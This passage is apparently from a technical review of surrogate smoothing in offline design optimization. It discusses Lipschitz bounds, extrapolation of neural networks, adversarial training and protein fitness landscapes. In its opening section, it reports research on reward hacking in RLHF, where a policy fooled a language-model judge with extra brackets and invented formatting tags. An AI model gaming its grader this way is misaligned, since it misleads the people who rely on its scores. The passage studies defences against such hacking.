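Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also leave the reward unchanged. They train a language model, called the policy, and penalize steepness in the space of the policy's own weights $\psi$. With $J(\psi)$ as the average reward of its answers, training maximizes

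$$J(\psi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\psi J(\psi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual protection is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of the starting model. It also limits how much the policy can learn. Gradient regularization sets no such limit on distance.

The argument for penalizing the gradient rests on a link between flat regions and accurate rewards. The penalty favours maxima where small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the reward. If the policy's answers are points in a continuous space, drawn from a Gaussian around a mean, changing the weights moves the mean. A maximum that is flat in the weights is then also fairly flat in the answers, provided the reward model has bounded curvature, so the policy will rarely produce two similar answers with very different rewards.

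Such pairs matter if the true reward has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so that two answers within a distance $\delta$ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the reward model separates them by more than some $K > L\delta$, it must be wrong about at least one. Suppose a fraction $P$ of the policy's answer pairs are of this kind. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss on pairs from the policy exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

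$$2\,\big(s(K) - s(L\delta)\big)^2 P,$$

where $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts a reward difference into a probability of preference. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, the minimum excess is 0.013.

The result shows that sharp pairs imply error, but a model without them can still be inaccurate. For example, a reward model that gives every answer the same reward has no sharp pairs, yet its loss is 0.69, the same as random guessing. The proof also does not apply directly to language models, because their answers are discrete and have no obvious distance between them.

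In experiments on a summarization task, with a large reward model used in place of human judgement, Ackermann and colleagues repeatedly reset the reference model of the KL penalty to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and then fell, and sharpness and the reward model's loss fell with it. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for one small model, but made almost no difference for another (82.5% and 82.0%).

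They then tested the explicit penalty on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came from either fixed rules or a small language model acting as judge. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K, in percent.

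| Task and model size | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rules, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rules, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
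| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The difference was largest with the language-model judge. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the 1.5B model's true accuracy fell to 1.9%. In the 0.5B run, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The penalty needs a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, which lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

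The comparison with the KL penalty is fairest on AlpacaFarm, where Ackermann and colleagues tuned both methods. They repeated the whole 1.5B experiment three times, and gradient regularization scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher each time. In the run with the most accurate reward model, reference resets scored higher than gradient regularization, at 42.4% against 40.2%. For the mathematics tasks, they did not tune the strength of either penalty, and they ran gradient regularization at a higher learning rate than the KL penalty.

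Some of the benefit may depend on details outside the theory. In theory, the second gradient should use fresh answers from the shifted policy, but the standard implementation reuses the old ones to save time. In a test on the summarization task with four penalty strengths and one run per setting, reuse reached a win rate of 58.4% at its best setting, compared with 53.0% for fresh answers. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra randomness of new answers.

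### Related defences

Evolution strategies average the objective over random changes to a policy's weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to 30 copies of a language model and moved its weights toward the copies with higher rewards. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. With a weak KL penalty or none, a standard reinforcement learning method sometimes trained the model to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, but evolution strategies never did, even without the penalty.

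Qiu and colleagues suggest that an isolated hack receives little reward when its neighbours in weight space score badly, but say that direct evidence for this smoothing explanation is still missing. It is also surprising that the method works at all, because by the error formula for a linear function, 30 samples in billions of dimensions should give almost pure noise. Qiu and colleagues speculate that only a few directions matter in a pre-trained model.

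Four other methods change the reward model or the rewards it gives, and none requires a broad maximum. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find answers that fool the reward model, then adds them to the reward model's training data. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained on adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the starting model. That could mean less hacking, but smaller differences between the scores of different answers would have the same effect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a policy that picks the highest-scoring of many answers, much as conservative objective models train against gradient ascent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026)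 keep the reward model frozen, train an auditor to recognize exploitative answers, and reduce the rewards for those answers.

### What carries over to design

The results apply most directly when the designer also trains a generator, such as a diffusion model that proposes molecules. The surrogate then serves as the reward model, and the designer can perturb the generator's outputs or weights in the same way.

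Ordinary gradient ascent updates a design $x$ directly rather than a policy, so the corresponding objective would be $\hat f(x) - \gamma\|\nabla_x \hat f(x)\|^2$. This penalty is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however narrow, because the gradient is zero there. It creates a valley around a narrow peak that may prevent the search from reaching it, but it does not lower the top. Policy training uses a new random batch at every step, which keeps the weights moving around a maximum and onto its steep sides, whereas a search on a fixed surrogate can settle exactly at the top. The worst-case objective with a fixed radius avoids this weakness if the search solves the inner minimization well.

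Tuning is also harder for a designer. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength and stopped training according to the win rate. An offline designer has to choose $r$, $\sigma$ or $\gamma$ without such feedback.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the reward has flat but incorrect maxima, the gradient norm would be misleading and their penalty could even cause reward hacking. They saw no such case in their experiments, but a surrogate that drifts far from its data could well have such maxima.

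## Does smoothing remove false maxima or move them?

The case for smoothing a surrogate rests on the claim of Yu and colleagues that a less sensitive surrogate gives gradient ascent fewer adversarial examples to find. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The search fails because of narrow errors, where the prediction rises sharply and the true objective does not.
2. Smoothing removes narrow errors wherever the search can go.
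3. Once they are gone, the surrogate's highest point is a design with a high true score.

Narrow errors are only one cause of failure. Ma and Zhao's ridge regressions had no narrow errors, yet on one task they overestimated their top picks from 1,000 candidates in every trial. Methods also differ in where they smooth the model. A cap on the global Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, but RoMA's pre-training smooths only around the data. The premise about the highest point is the weakest, because smoothness limits how fast a prediction can change but does not ensure that it changes in the right direction.

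### What a slope limit guarantees

Suppose the surrogate has Lipschitz constant $K$ and its predictions are within $e$ of the measured score at every data point. At a design $x$, the prediction can exceed the prediction at data point $x_i$ by at most $K\|x - x_i\|$, and that prediction is at most $y_i + e$. This holds for every data point, so the lowest of the resulting limits applies:

$$\hat f(x) \le \min_i\big(y_i + e + K\|x - x_i\|\big).$$

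To limit the overestimation, we also need to know how fast the true objective can fall. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$ and the measurements are exact, then $f(x) \ge y_i - L\|x - x_i\|$. Subtracting this from the limit on the prediction, and using the nearest data point, gives

$$\hat f(x) - f(x) \le e + (K + L)\,d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest data point. If the measurements are wrong by up to $\nu$, the limit rises by $\nu$. The same result follows from a rule in the survey by Luo and colleagues, that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. The error $\hat f - f$ therefore has a constant of at most $K + L$.

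With $K = 2$, $L = 1$ and $e = 0.05$, the overestimation is at most 0.2 in a gap of 0.1 between two data points on a line, because no design there is more than 0.05 from the data. A spike 2 units high cannot exist in that gap. At a distance of 3 from the data, the limit is 9.05, and the surrogate reaches it if its predictions rise at the full slope of 2 while the true objective falls at its full slope of 1.

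Lowering $K$ does not remove the term $L\,d(x)$, which comes from the true objective alone. It may also increase $e$. To fit two data points within $e$, the surrogate needs

$$K \ge \frac{|y_i - y_j| - 2e}{\|x_i - x_j\|},$$

so a tight enough cap forces errors at the data points themselves.

In high dimensions, few designs are close to the data. Two random points in a 60-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are typically about 3.2 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 random points to another random point is usually more than 2 away. With $K = L = 1$, the bound then allows an overestimation of more than 4, which is uninformative if the scores run from 0 to 1. Real designs often cluster more tightly than random points, but the bound can be uninformative even for designs that lie between data points.

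### A quadratic example

Let the true objective be $f(x) = 1 - (x-1)^2$, which peaks at $x = 1$ with a score of 1. The offline data are three designs at 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with scores of 0, 0.4375 and 0.75, and the search may go anywhere from 0 to 3. The least-squares line through the data is

$$\hat f(x) = 0.021 + 1.5x.$$

The straight-line surrogate misses the measured scores by at most 0.042. It has no curvature, and its slope of 1.5 is the lowest maximum slope possible for a function that rises by 0.75 between the first and last data points. No surrogate with the same rise is smoother, as measured by curvature and maximum slope.

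A second surrogate adds to the line a false peak 5 units high and 0.01 wide at $x = 0.35$. It fits the data exactly as well as the line does, because no data point lies under the peak. A slope cap of 2 would reduce the peak's height to less than 0.01. The next table compares the highest points of the two surrogates.

| Surrogate | Highest point | Prediction | True score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
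| Line with spike | $x = 0.35$ | 5.55 | 0.58 | 4.97 |
| Line alone | $x = 3$ | 4.52 | −3.00 | 7.52 |

Smoothing removed the spike and moved the maximum to the edge of the search range. The new design is much worse than both the old one and every design in the data. Anyone who looked only at the predictions would conclude the opposite, since the highest prediction fell from 5.55 to 4.52.

The effect of smoothing depends on whether the search reaches the spike. Gradient ascent with small steps from $x = 0.25$ stops at the spike, so removing it changes the result from 0.58 to −3. From $x = 0.5$, the search never reaches the spike and ends at 3 with either surrogate.

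A less smooth model would have solved this problem. A quadratic through the three data points recovers the true objective exactly, but its slope reaches 4 on the search range and its curvature is 2, so a strong penalty on either slope or curvature would favour the line. If the measurements had errors of 0.05 in the scores, the data could not show whether the line or the curve was correct.

### Why the maximum moves to the edge

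Every continuous surrogate on a closed, bounded search range has a highest point, so training can move that point but cannot remove it. If the highest point is inside the range and the surrogate is differentiable there, the slope at that point is zero. So if smoothing flattens the bumps until no point inside the range has zero slope, the maximum must be on the boundary.

A linear surrogate $w \cdot x + b$ is the simplest case. If each variable has its own lower and upper limit, the surrogate's maximum has every variable with a positive weight at its upper limit and every variable with a negative weight at its lower limit. The search therefore ends at a corner of the design space, however small the weights are. A small slope fitted to data in the middle of the space is poor evidence that the true objective peaks at a corner, although some objectives do.

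Neural networks with rectified linear units behave this way far from the data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear, plus an offset, in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to show that the prediction eventually follows a single straight line along any ray, a straight path that starts at the origin and never ends. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it and can change regions only finitely many times. The argument also covers networks with MaxMin activations, which are piecewise linear too. A slope cap limits how steep the last line is, but the line can still rise forever.

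This argument does not establish how far away the last line begins, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it usually begins close to the training data. They trained networks on several nonlinear functions, and straight lines fitted to the predictions along directions leading out of the training range always explained more than 99% of the variance. They also proved that, for two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and trained in very small steps, the slope comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extends the result on linear behaviour to fully connected networks of any depth.

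As a result, the networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They did extrapolate linear functions, provided the training data covered every direction from the origin. An objective with a peak beyond the data is not linear, and linear extrapolation errs in the dangerous direction by overestimating it, because each further change raises the true objective by less as it approaches a rounded peak.

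### Smooth activations and bounded ones

Rounding a network's kinks does not prevent this drift. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units to fit $x^2$ between −3 and 3, using three activations. With rectified linear units, the prediction outside that range roughly followed the tangent at the edge of the data, which is $6x - 9$ on the right.

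The second activation was GELU, a smooth curve that approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. The GELU network grew without limit in both directions because some units have positive input weights and become linear on the right, while others have negative weights and become linear on the left. Rocha and colleagues counted 34 units of the first kind and 30 of the second, and the network's slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. Of 15 networks of different widths, 14 behaved this way. RoMA's softplus activation has the same shape far from zero, so its surrogates should drift for the same reason.

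The sigmoid network levelled off because each of its units has a bounded output, but its plateaus were at about 20 and 23, more than twice the highest training score of 9. In a design problem, a search could climb a long way toward such a plateau while the true score fell.

### Evidence that networks become cautious

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence against unlimited drift. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as corrupted photographs or sketches. The predictions tended to approach a constant, often close to the best single prediction a model could make without using its input. With squared error, that best prediction is the average training score. If a surrogate's predictions returned to this average away from its data, the search would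 gain nothing by going there.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the signals inside the networks. A trained weight matrix strongly amplifies only the few directions that the training inputs use. Signals from unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions and therefore shrink from layer to layer, until the fixed offsets $b_i$ determine most of the output.

A design search reverses that mechanism, because gradient ascent picks the direction that the weights amplify most. In 5,000 dimensions, moving along a linear surrogate's gradient changes its prediction about 70 times as much as a typical random move of the same length. The surrogate's predictions can therefore look almost constant on randomly chosen unfamiliar designs and still drift steadily under optimization. Kang and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the cases where predictions did not return to the constant.

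Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and also trained it to be unconfident on random noise. On new noise images, its average confidence in its top class was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. They then changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise that confidence. The average rose to 98.5%, although the images still looked like noise.

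Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by network type, limiting their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Plain surrogates for offline design are usually of this type.

### Adversarially trained classifiers away from their data

Classifiers allow a more direct test of local smoothing. Adversarial training fits a classifier to training images after each has been given the small change that most increases the loss, so that the classifier's output stays nearly constant around the data. If this smoothness carried over to inputs unlike the training data, these classifiers should be much less confident about images that belong to none of their classes.

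*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) measured both properties on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack found within a distance of 0.5. Confidence is the classifier's average confidence in its top class on images from other datasets, and would ideally be close to 10%. All values are percentages.

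| Training | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, SVHN | Confidence, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 62.0 | 0.9 | 61.5 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 65.0 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 49.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 73.3 | 31.9 | 68.4 | 12.1 |

Adversarial training made the classifiers far more stable around the data but only slightly less confident elsewhere, and on SVHN the larger radius made them more confident. RATIO, the method that Augustin and colleagues propose, also trains the classifier to be unconfident on a large collection of unrelated images and on slightly altered versions of them. Most of the fall in confidence comes from this additional training rather than from the smoothing around the training images.

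Local smoothing still had some effect on optimized inputs. Augustin and colleagues attacked the unrelated images to raise the classifier's confidence, then compared them with ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, the test image got the higher confidence in 1.6% of pairs with ordinary training, 57.4% with adversarial training at radius 0.5, and 83.6% with RATIO. Adversarial training therefore made false confidence harder to produce, though its result is not much above the 50% expected by chance.

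Hein and colleagues tested how far such training reaches. Their method, ACET, enforces low confidence on noise images and on the altered versions within 0.3 of them that the network is most confident about. In theory, it cannot work at every distance, because the outputs of a network with rectified linear units grow linearly along almost every ray, so the confidence in one class approaches 100%. To find where this happens, they multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. They also brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

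| Measure | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | $3.0\times10^{15}$ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Overconfident in valid range, ordinary | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Overconfident in valid range, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

On three of the four datasets, ACET moved the false confidence outward without removing it. It was often very effective within the valid pixel range, which suggests that moving false maxima far enough away may be enough if the search range is bounded. But ACET needs examples of inputs that should get low confidence, and an offline designer cannot be sure which unfamiliar designs should score low, since some may be the improvements the designer is looking for.

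A classifier's confidence also differs from a predicted score because it cannot exceed 100% and depends on differences between several outputs. The experiments show that smoothness near the data does not extend far from it, but they do not measure how much a smoothed surrogate would overestimate the score of a molecule or a robot.

A different architecture can rule out drift. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped curves centred on the training points, become unconfident far from the data. For a surrogate of the form $\hat f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp(-\gamma\|x - x_i\|^2)$, the same reasoning gives

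$$|\hat f(x)| \le e^{-\gamma\, d(x)^2}\sum_i |\alpha_i|.$$

If the coefficients add up to 100 in absolute value and $\gamma = 1$, no prediction at a distance of 3 from the data can exceed 0.013. When scores are measured relative to their average, any high maximum must therefore be near the data. The Gaussian process that did well on Ant has the same property. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) changes the architecture of a classifier so that it provably avoids overconfidence far from the data. These models are protected because they are built to return to a safe value far from the data, which a limit on slope does not ensure.

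### Short searches and distance limits

Defenders of smoothing can reply that a search typically starts at good designs in the data and takes a limited number of steps. Near those designs, small ripples and spikes may do more harm than drift, and removing them lets the gradient follow the broad trend that the data support.

The bound makes this reply precise. In plain gradient ascent, each step has a length of at most $\eta K$, so after $T$ steps from a data point the design is at most $\eta K T$ away. The overestimation is then at most

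$$e + (K + L)\,\eta K T.$$

The slope cap now limits both the error per unit of distance and the distance itself. With $e = 0$, $L = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 20$, lowering $K$ from 2 to 1 cuts the limit from 12 to 4. The cap's effect on distance largely disappears with Adam, whose steps hardly shrink on a flatter surrogate.

The reply also fits Qian and colleagues' result that accuracy along the optimizer's path can be enough. For gradient descent on convex problems, the learned gradients must be accurate along that path. Smoothing can help by removing false ripples from the gradient, but it cannot supply a trend that is missing from the data.

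In the quadratic example, the surrogate's gradient is always 1.5, while the true gradient is $2(1-x)$, so the two have the same sign until $x = 1$. Gradient ascent from $x = 0.5$ with $\eta = 0.1$ moves by 0.15 per step. After three steps it is at 0.95, where the true score is 0.998, almost the best possible. After seven steps the true score has fallen to 0.70, below its starting value, and on the seventeenth step the search reaches the edge. The surrogate's prediction rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

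A designer can also limit the distance directly by allowing only designs within $r$ of a data point. The next table applies this limit to the quadratic example. The last column gives the bound with $K = 1.5$, $L = 4$ and $e = 0.042$.

| Distance limit $r$ | Chosen design | Prediction | True score | Overestimation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 2.79 |
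| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.27 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 5.54 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.02 | 0.00 | 3.02 | 8.29 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.52 | −3.00 | 7.52 | 13.79 |

Any limit below 1 gives a better design than the best one in the data. But a distance limit by itself would not have removed the spike at 0.35, which is only 0.1 from a data point. The bound shows why a designer needs both limits. With $L = 1$ and a perfect fit, the largest possible overestimation is:

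| Slope cap $K$ | Within 0.05 of the data | Within 2.5 of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20.05 | 1,002.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 7.5 |

To keep the overestimation below a tolerance $\tau$, the designer can set $r = (\tau - e)/(K + L)$. $L$ is hard to choose because the offline data give only a lower bound on it. In the quadratic example, the steepest slope between two data points is 1.75, while the true objective has a slope of 4 at the edge of the search range. The source critic of Yao and colleagues avoids choosing $r$ and $L$ by penalizing distance from the data, but choosing the strength of the penalty raises a similar problem.

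RoMA's step-size rule limits the predicted score, which is a poor substitute for limiting how far the search moves. If the surrogate's slope is at most $K$, the search must move at least $1/K$ for each unit of predicted rise. Halving $K$ doubles this minimum distance, so a flatter surrogate can let the search go farther before the rule stops it, and the true score may fall along the way.

Even with both limits, smoothness cannot guarantee an improvement. According to the bound, the true score of a chosen design is at least $\hat f(x) - e - (K + L)\,d(x)$. But the prediction is at most $y_i + e + K\,d(x)$, where $y_i$ is the score of the nearest data point. This lower bound on the true score is therefore at most $y_i - L\,d(x)$, which is below the score of a design the designer already has. A new design may well be better, as the quadratic example shows, but expecting this requires assuming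 that the trend in the data continues.

### Measurements that would decide the question

To test whether smoothing removes false maxima or moves them, an experiment would train the same surrogate with and without smoothing, run the same search on both from the same starting designs, and record the prediction, the true score and the distance to the nearest data point at every step. If smoothing removes false maxima, the surrogate should overestimate the designs the search chooses by less, both overall and among designs equally far from the data. If smoothing only moves them, the overestimation should fall near the data, but the search on the smoothed surrogate should end farther away with an error at least as large.

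True scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations from a third, that the smoothed search hardly moves. In the reruns on Ant, RoMA did far better than gradient ascent but hardly improved on the best design in the data. Either a more accurate surrogate or a search that stayed near its starting points could produce that result. Measuring how far the final designs are from their starting points would help to tell the two apart.

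Average accuracy on held-out designs cannot replace these measurements either. Ma and Zhao show that if a surrogate overestimates a fraction $p$ of random candidates by more than $\tau$, the probability that its top pick from $N$ candidates is overestimated by that much can be as high as about $Np$. An error rate of 0.1% could affect almost 13% of picks from 128 candidates. They recommend testing the picks directly, by repeatedly drawing a set of candidates and measuring the quality of the surrogate's top pick. Across 432 fitted surrogates, a test of this kind with 120 rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the surrogates' actual search performance. For $R^2$, the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33. Their candidates came from finite lists, so a test for gradient ascent would have to run the full search in each round.

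The published studies of smoothing provide only parts of this evidence. Yu and colleagues report the true scores of RoMA's designs but not how much the model overestimated them. Dao and colleagues designed BOSS and IGNITE to make the surrogate less sensitive to changes in its weights. They compare early and late search results for BOSS and measure sharpness for IGNITE, but neither result measures overestimation. Ma and Zhao measure the overestimation of chosen candidates, but they compare different types of model rather than smoothed and unsmoothed versions of the same model. Younger's planning study comes closest because it compares predicted with actual returns. In that study, models with a slope bound of 1.5 still overestimated returns. Ant would suit the full experiment because ordinary gradient ascent fails badly on it and the simulator can score every design along the path.

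## When the true objective is rugged

A smooth surrogate cannot reproduce the many peaks and sudden drops of a rugged objective, so smoothing introduces error even when it removes false maxima. The size of that error depends on how rugged the true objective is.

### Measuring ruggedness

Biologists call the map from sequences to scores a fitness landscape, where "fitness" is whatever property the experiment measures. Two sequences are neighbours if they differ at one position, and a local optimum is a sequence that scores higher than all its neighbours. The simplest measure of ruggedness is the share of sequences that are local optima.

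The NK model generates artificial landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. Each of a sequence's $N$ positions adds a random amount to the score, and that amount depends on the letter at that position and the letters at $k$ other positions. With $k = 0$, the positions are independent and there is a single peak. With $k = N - 1$, changing one letter redraws every contribution, so the scores of neighbours are unrelated. A sequence with $m$ neighbours is then a local optimum with probability $1/(m+1)$, because it and its neighbours are all equally likely to have the highest score. For 15 positions with two possible letters each, that is about 6%.

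Real landscapes cover much of this range. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, collected 155 landscapes of DNA, RNA and proteins in which experimenters had measured every possible sequence. The share of sequences that were local optima ranged from about 0% to 5% across landscapes. These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on how many neighbours each sequence has. A completely random landscape has 4% local optima for sequences of eight DNA bases, which have 24 neighbours each, but 1.3% for sequences of four protein positions, which have 76.

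Multiple peaks arise from epistasis, which means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. For mutations $a$ and $b$, its size is

$$\varepsilon = f(ab) - f(a) - f(b) + f(0),$$

where $f(0)$ is the score without either mutation. Suppose the original sequence scores 1.0, each mutation alone lowers the score to 0.4, and the two together raise it to 1.5. Then $\varepsilon = 1.7$. Each mutation is harmful alone but helpful once the other is present, a pattern called reciprocal sign epistasis. A search that changes one letter at a time and never accepts a lower score cannot get from 1.0 to 1.5 by this route.

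Green fluorescent protein (GFP), a glowing jellyfish protein, is an example with three mutations. In *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution*, Nie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a search that proposed thousands of GFP variants. On a scale where the brightest measured variant scores 1, proposals with one of the three mutations averaged 0.07, those with two averaged 0.23, and those with all three averaged 0.91. A learned model predicted these scores, but earlier laboratory work had confirmed the combination.

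High scores can also be rare. Nie and colleagues describe two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, for which experimenters measured most of the 160,000 possible variants at four positions. Only 2.4% of the GB1 variants bind their target better than the natural protein. On a scale from 0 to 1, 98.7% of the PhoQ variants score below 0.1, and 63.7% score exactly zero.

Chemists use the term activity cliff for two similar molecules with very different potency, often a hundredfold or more. The structure–activity landscape index measures the slope between two molecules, which is their difference in potency divided by their dissimilarity (one minus their similarity). If two molecules have a similarity of 0.9 and their potencies differ a thousandfold, or 3 units on a logarithmic scale, the index is 30. Other roughness indices describe a whole dataset. One kind is computed by grouping the molecules into larger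 and larger clusters, replacing each potency with its cluster's average, and measuring how quickly the spread of values shrinks. The spread shrinks quickly if similar molecules have different potencies.

Rugged landscapes are also harder to predict. Huang and colleagues tested Evo2, a large model trained on DNA, on their 155 landscapes and compared its accuracy with 20 landscape features. Half of the features had a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.6 in absolute value, and accuracy was lowest on rugged landscapes with much epistasis. A designer with a rugged objective therefore has to guard against more prediction errors, but smoothing can also do more harm.

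### The error that a slope cap forces

A tight slope cap forces errors even at the data points, as the earlier lower limit on $K$ showed. If two designs $u$ and $v$ have true scores that differ by $\Delta$, the surrogate's predictions for them can differ by at most $K\|u-v\|$. Its errors at $u$ and $v$ make up the rest, so the larger of them is at least

$$\frac{\Delta - K\|u-v\|}{2}.$$

If the designs are 0.1 apart and their scores differ by 2, a surrogate with $K = 5$ must be wrong by at least 0.75 at one of them, regardless of how much data or training it gets. As the distance shrinks to zero, this minimum error approaches half the difference in scores, whatever the value of $K$.

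If the surrogate splits the error evenly, the cap itself makes it overestimate the lower design by 0.75 and underestimate the higher one by 0.75. The surrogate still ranks the lower design below its neighbour, but may rank it above a good design elsewhere.

When a high-scoring design has many low-scoring neighbours, squared-error training puts most of the error on the high-scoring design. Suppose one protein variant scores 2, its 76 neighbours all score 0, and the cap lets neighbouring predictions differ by at most 0.5. The best fit predicts about 0.02 for the neighbours and 0.52 for the peak. The peak's prediction is 1.48 too low and accounts for almost all of the squared error. Raising it further would mean raising all 76 neighbours' predictions too, which would add more squared error than it removed.

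### How averaging shrinks a real peak

Averaging the predictions around a design has a similar effect. Take a peak of height $h$ with the shape of a Gaussian curve,

$$f(x) = h\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

and average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The exponential is a product of one factor per coordinate. At the top of the peak, each factor averages $w/\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$, so the height falls to

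$$h\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+s^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

In one dimension, averaging with $s = 0.3$ lowers a peak of height 2 and width 0.1 to 0.63, but lowers a hill of height 1 and width 1 only to 0.96. The search therefore selects the hill instead of the peak once $s$ exceeds about 0.18.

In more dimensions, much less averaging is enough. With $s$ at only 0.05, the heights become:

| Dimensions | Narrow peak | Broad hill |
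|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.93 |

In 60 dimensions, the number of parameters in the Ant task, the preference already switches at $s \approx 0.015$. These figures assume that the peak is narrow in every direction. If it is narrow in only three directions and very broad in the rest, the relevant $d$ is 3.

The formula depends only on a peak's height and width, so averaging shrinks a real peak exactly as much as a false one of the same shape. Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on how common real narrow peaks are. Suppose that a narrow peak in the surrogate is real with probability $p$, that a false one has a true score of 0, and that the hill is certainly real. Testing the peak then yields $2p$ on average and testing the hill yields 1, so the peak is the better choice if $p$ is above one half. With $s = 0.3$, the search picks the hill regardless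 of $p$. A laboratory that can test 128 designs could include both, but only if the search returns both.

### Graph-based smoothing of proteins

The best-known success of smoothing on a rugged objective comes from protein design. Kirjner, Samusevich and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes*, smooth the training labels instead of constraining the network. They accept that real protein landscapes are not smooth, and argue that a smoothed version can still be easier to search. Their method, Gibbs sampling with Graph-based Smoothing (GGS), works as follows:

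1. Train a neural network on the offline data in the usual way.
2. Make new sequences by randomly mutating those in the data, until there are 250,000 in total, and use the network's predictions as their labels.
3. Build a graph by connecting each sequence to its nearest neighbours, where distance is the number of mutations between two sequences.
4. Smooth the labels over the graph.
5. Train the network again on the smoothed labels.
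6. Search the new network for sequences with high predictions.

The smoothing step uses Tikhonov regularization, which balances closeness to the old labels $Y$ against differences between connected sequences. It finds the labels $\hat Y$ that minimize

$$\|Y - \hat Y\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{(i,j)} (\hat y_i - \hat y_j)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the connections in the graph and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives

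$$\hat Y = (I + \gamma L)^{-1}\, Y.$$

Here $L$ is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each sequence's number of connections on the diagonal and $-1$ for every connected pair.

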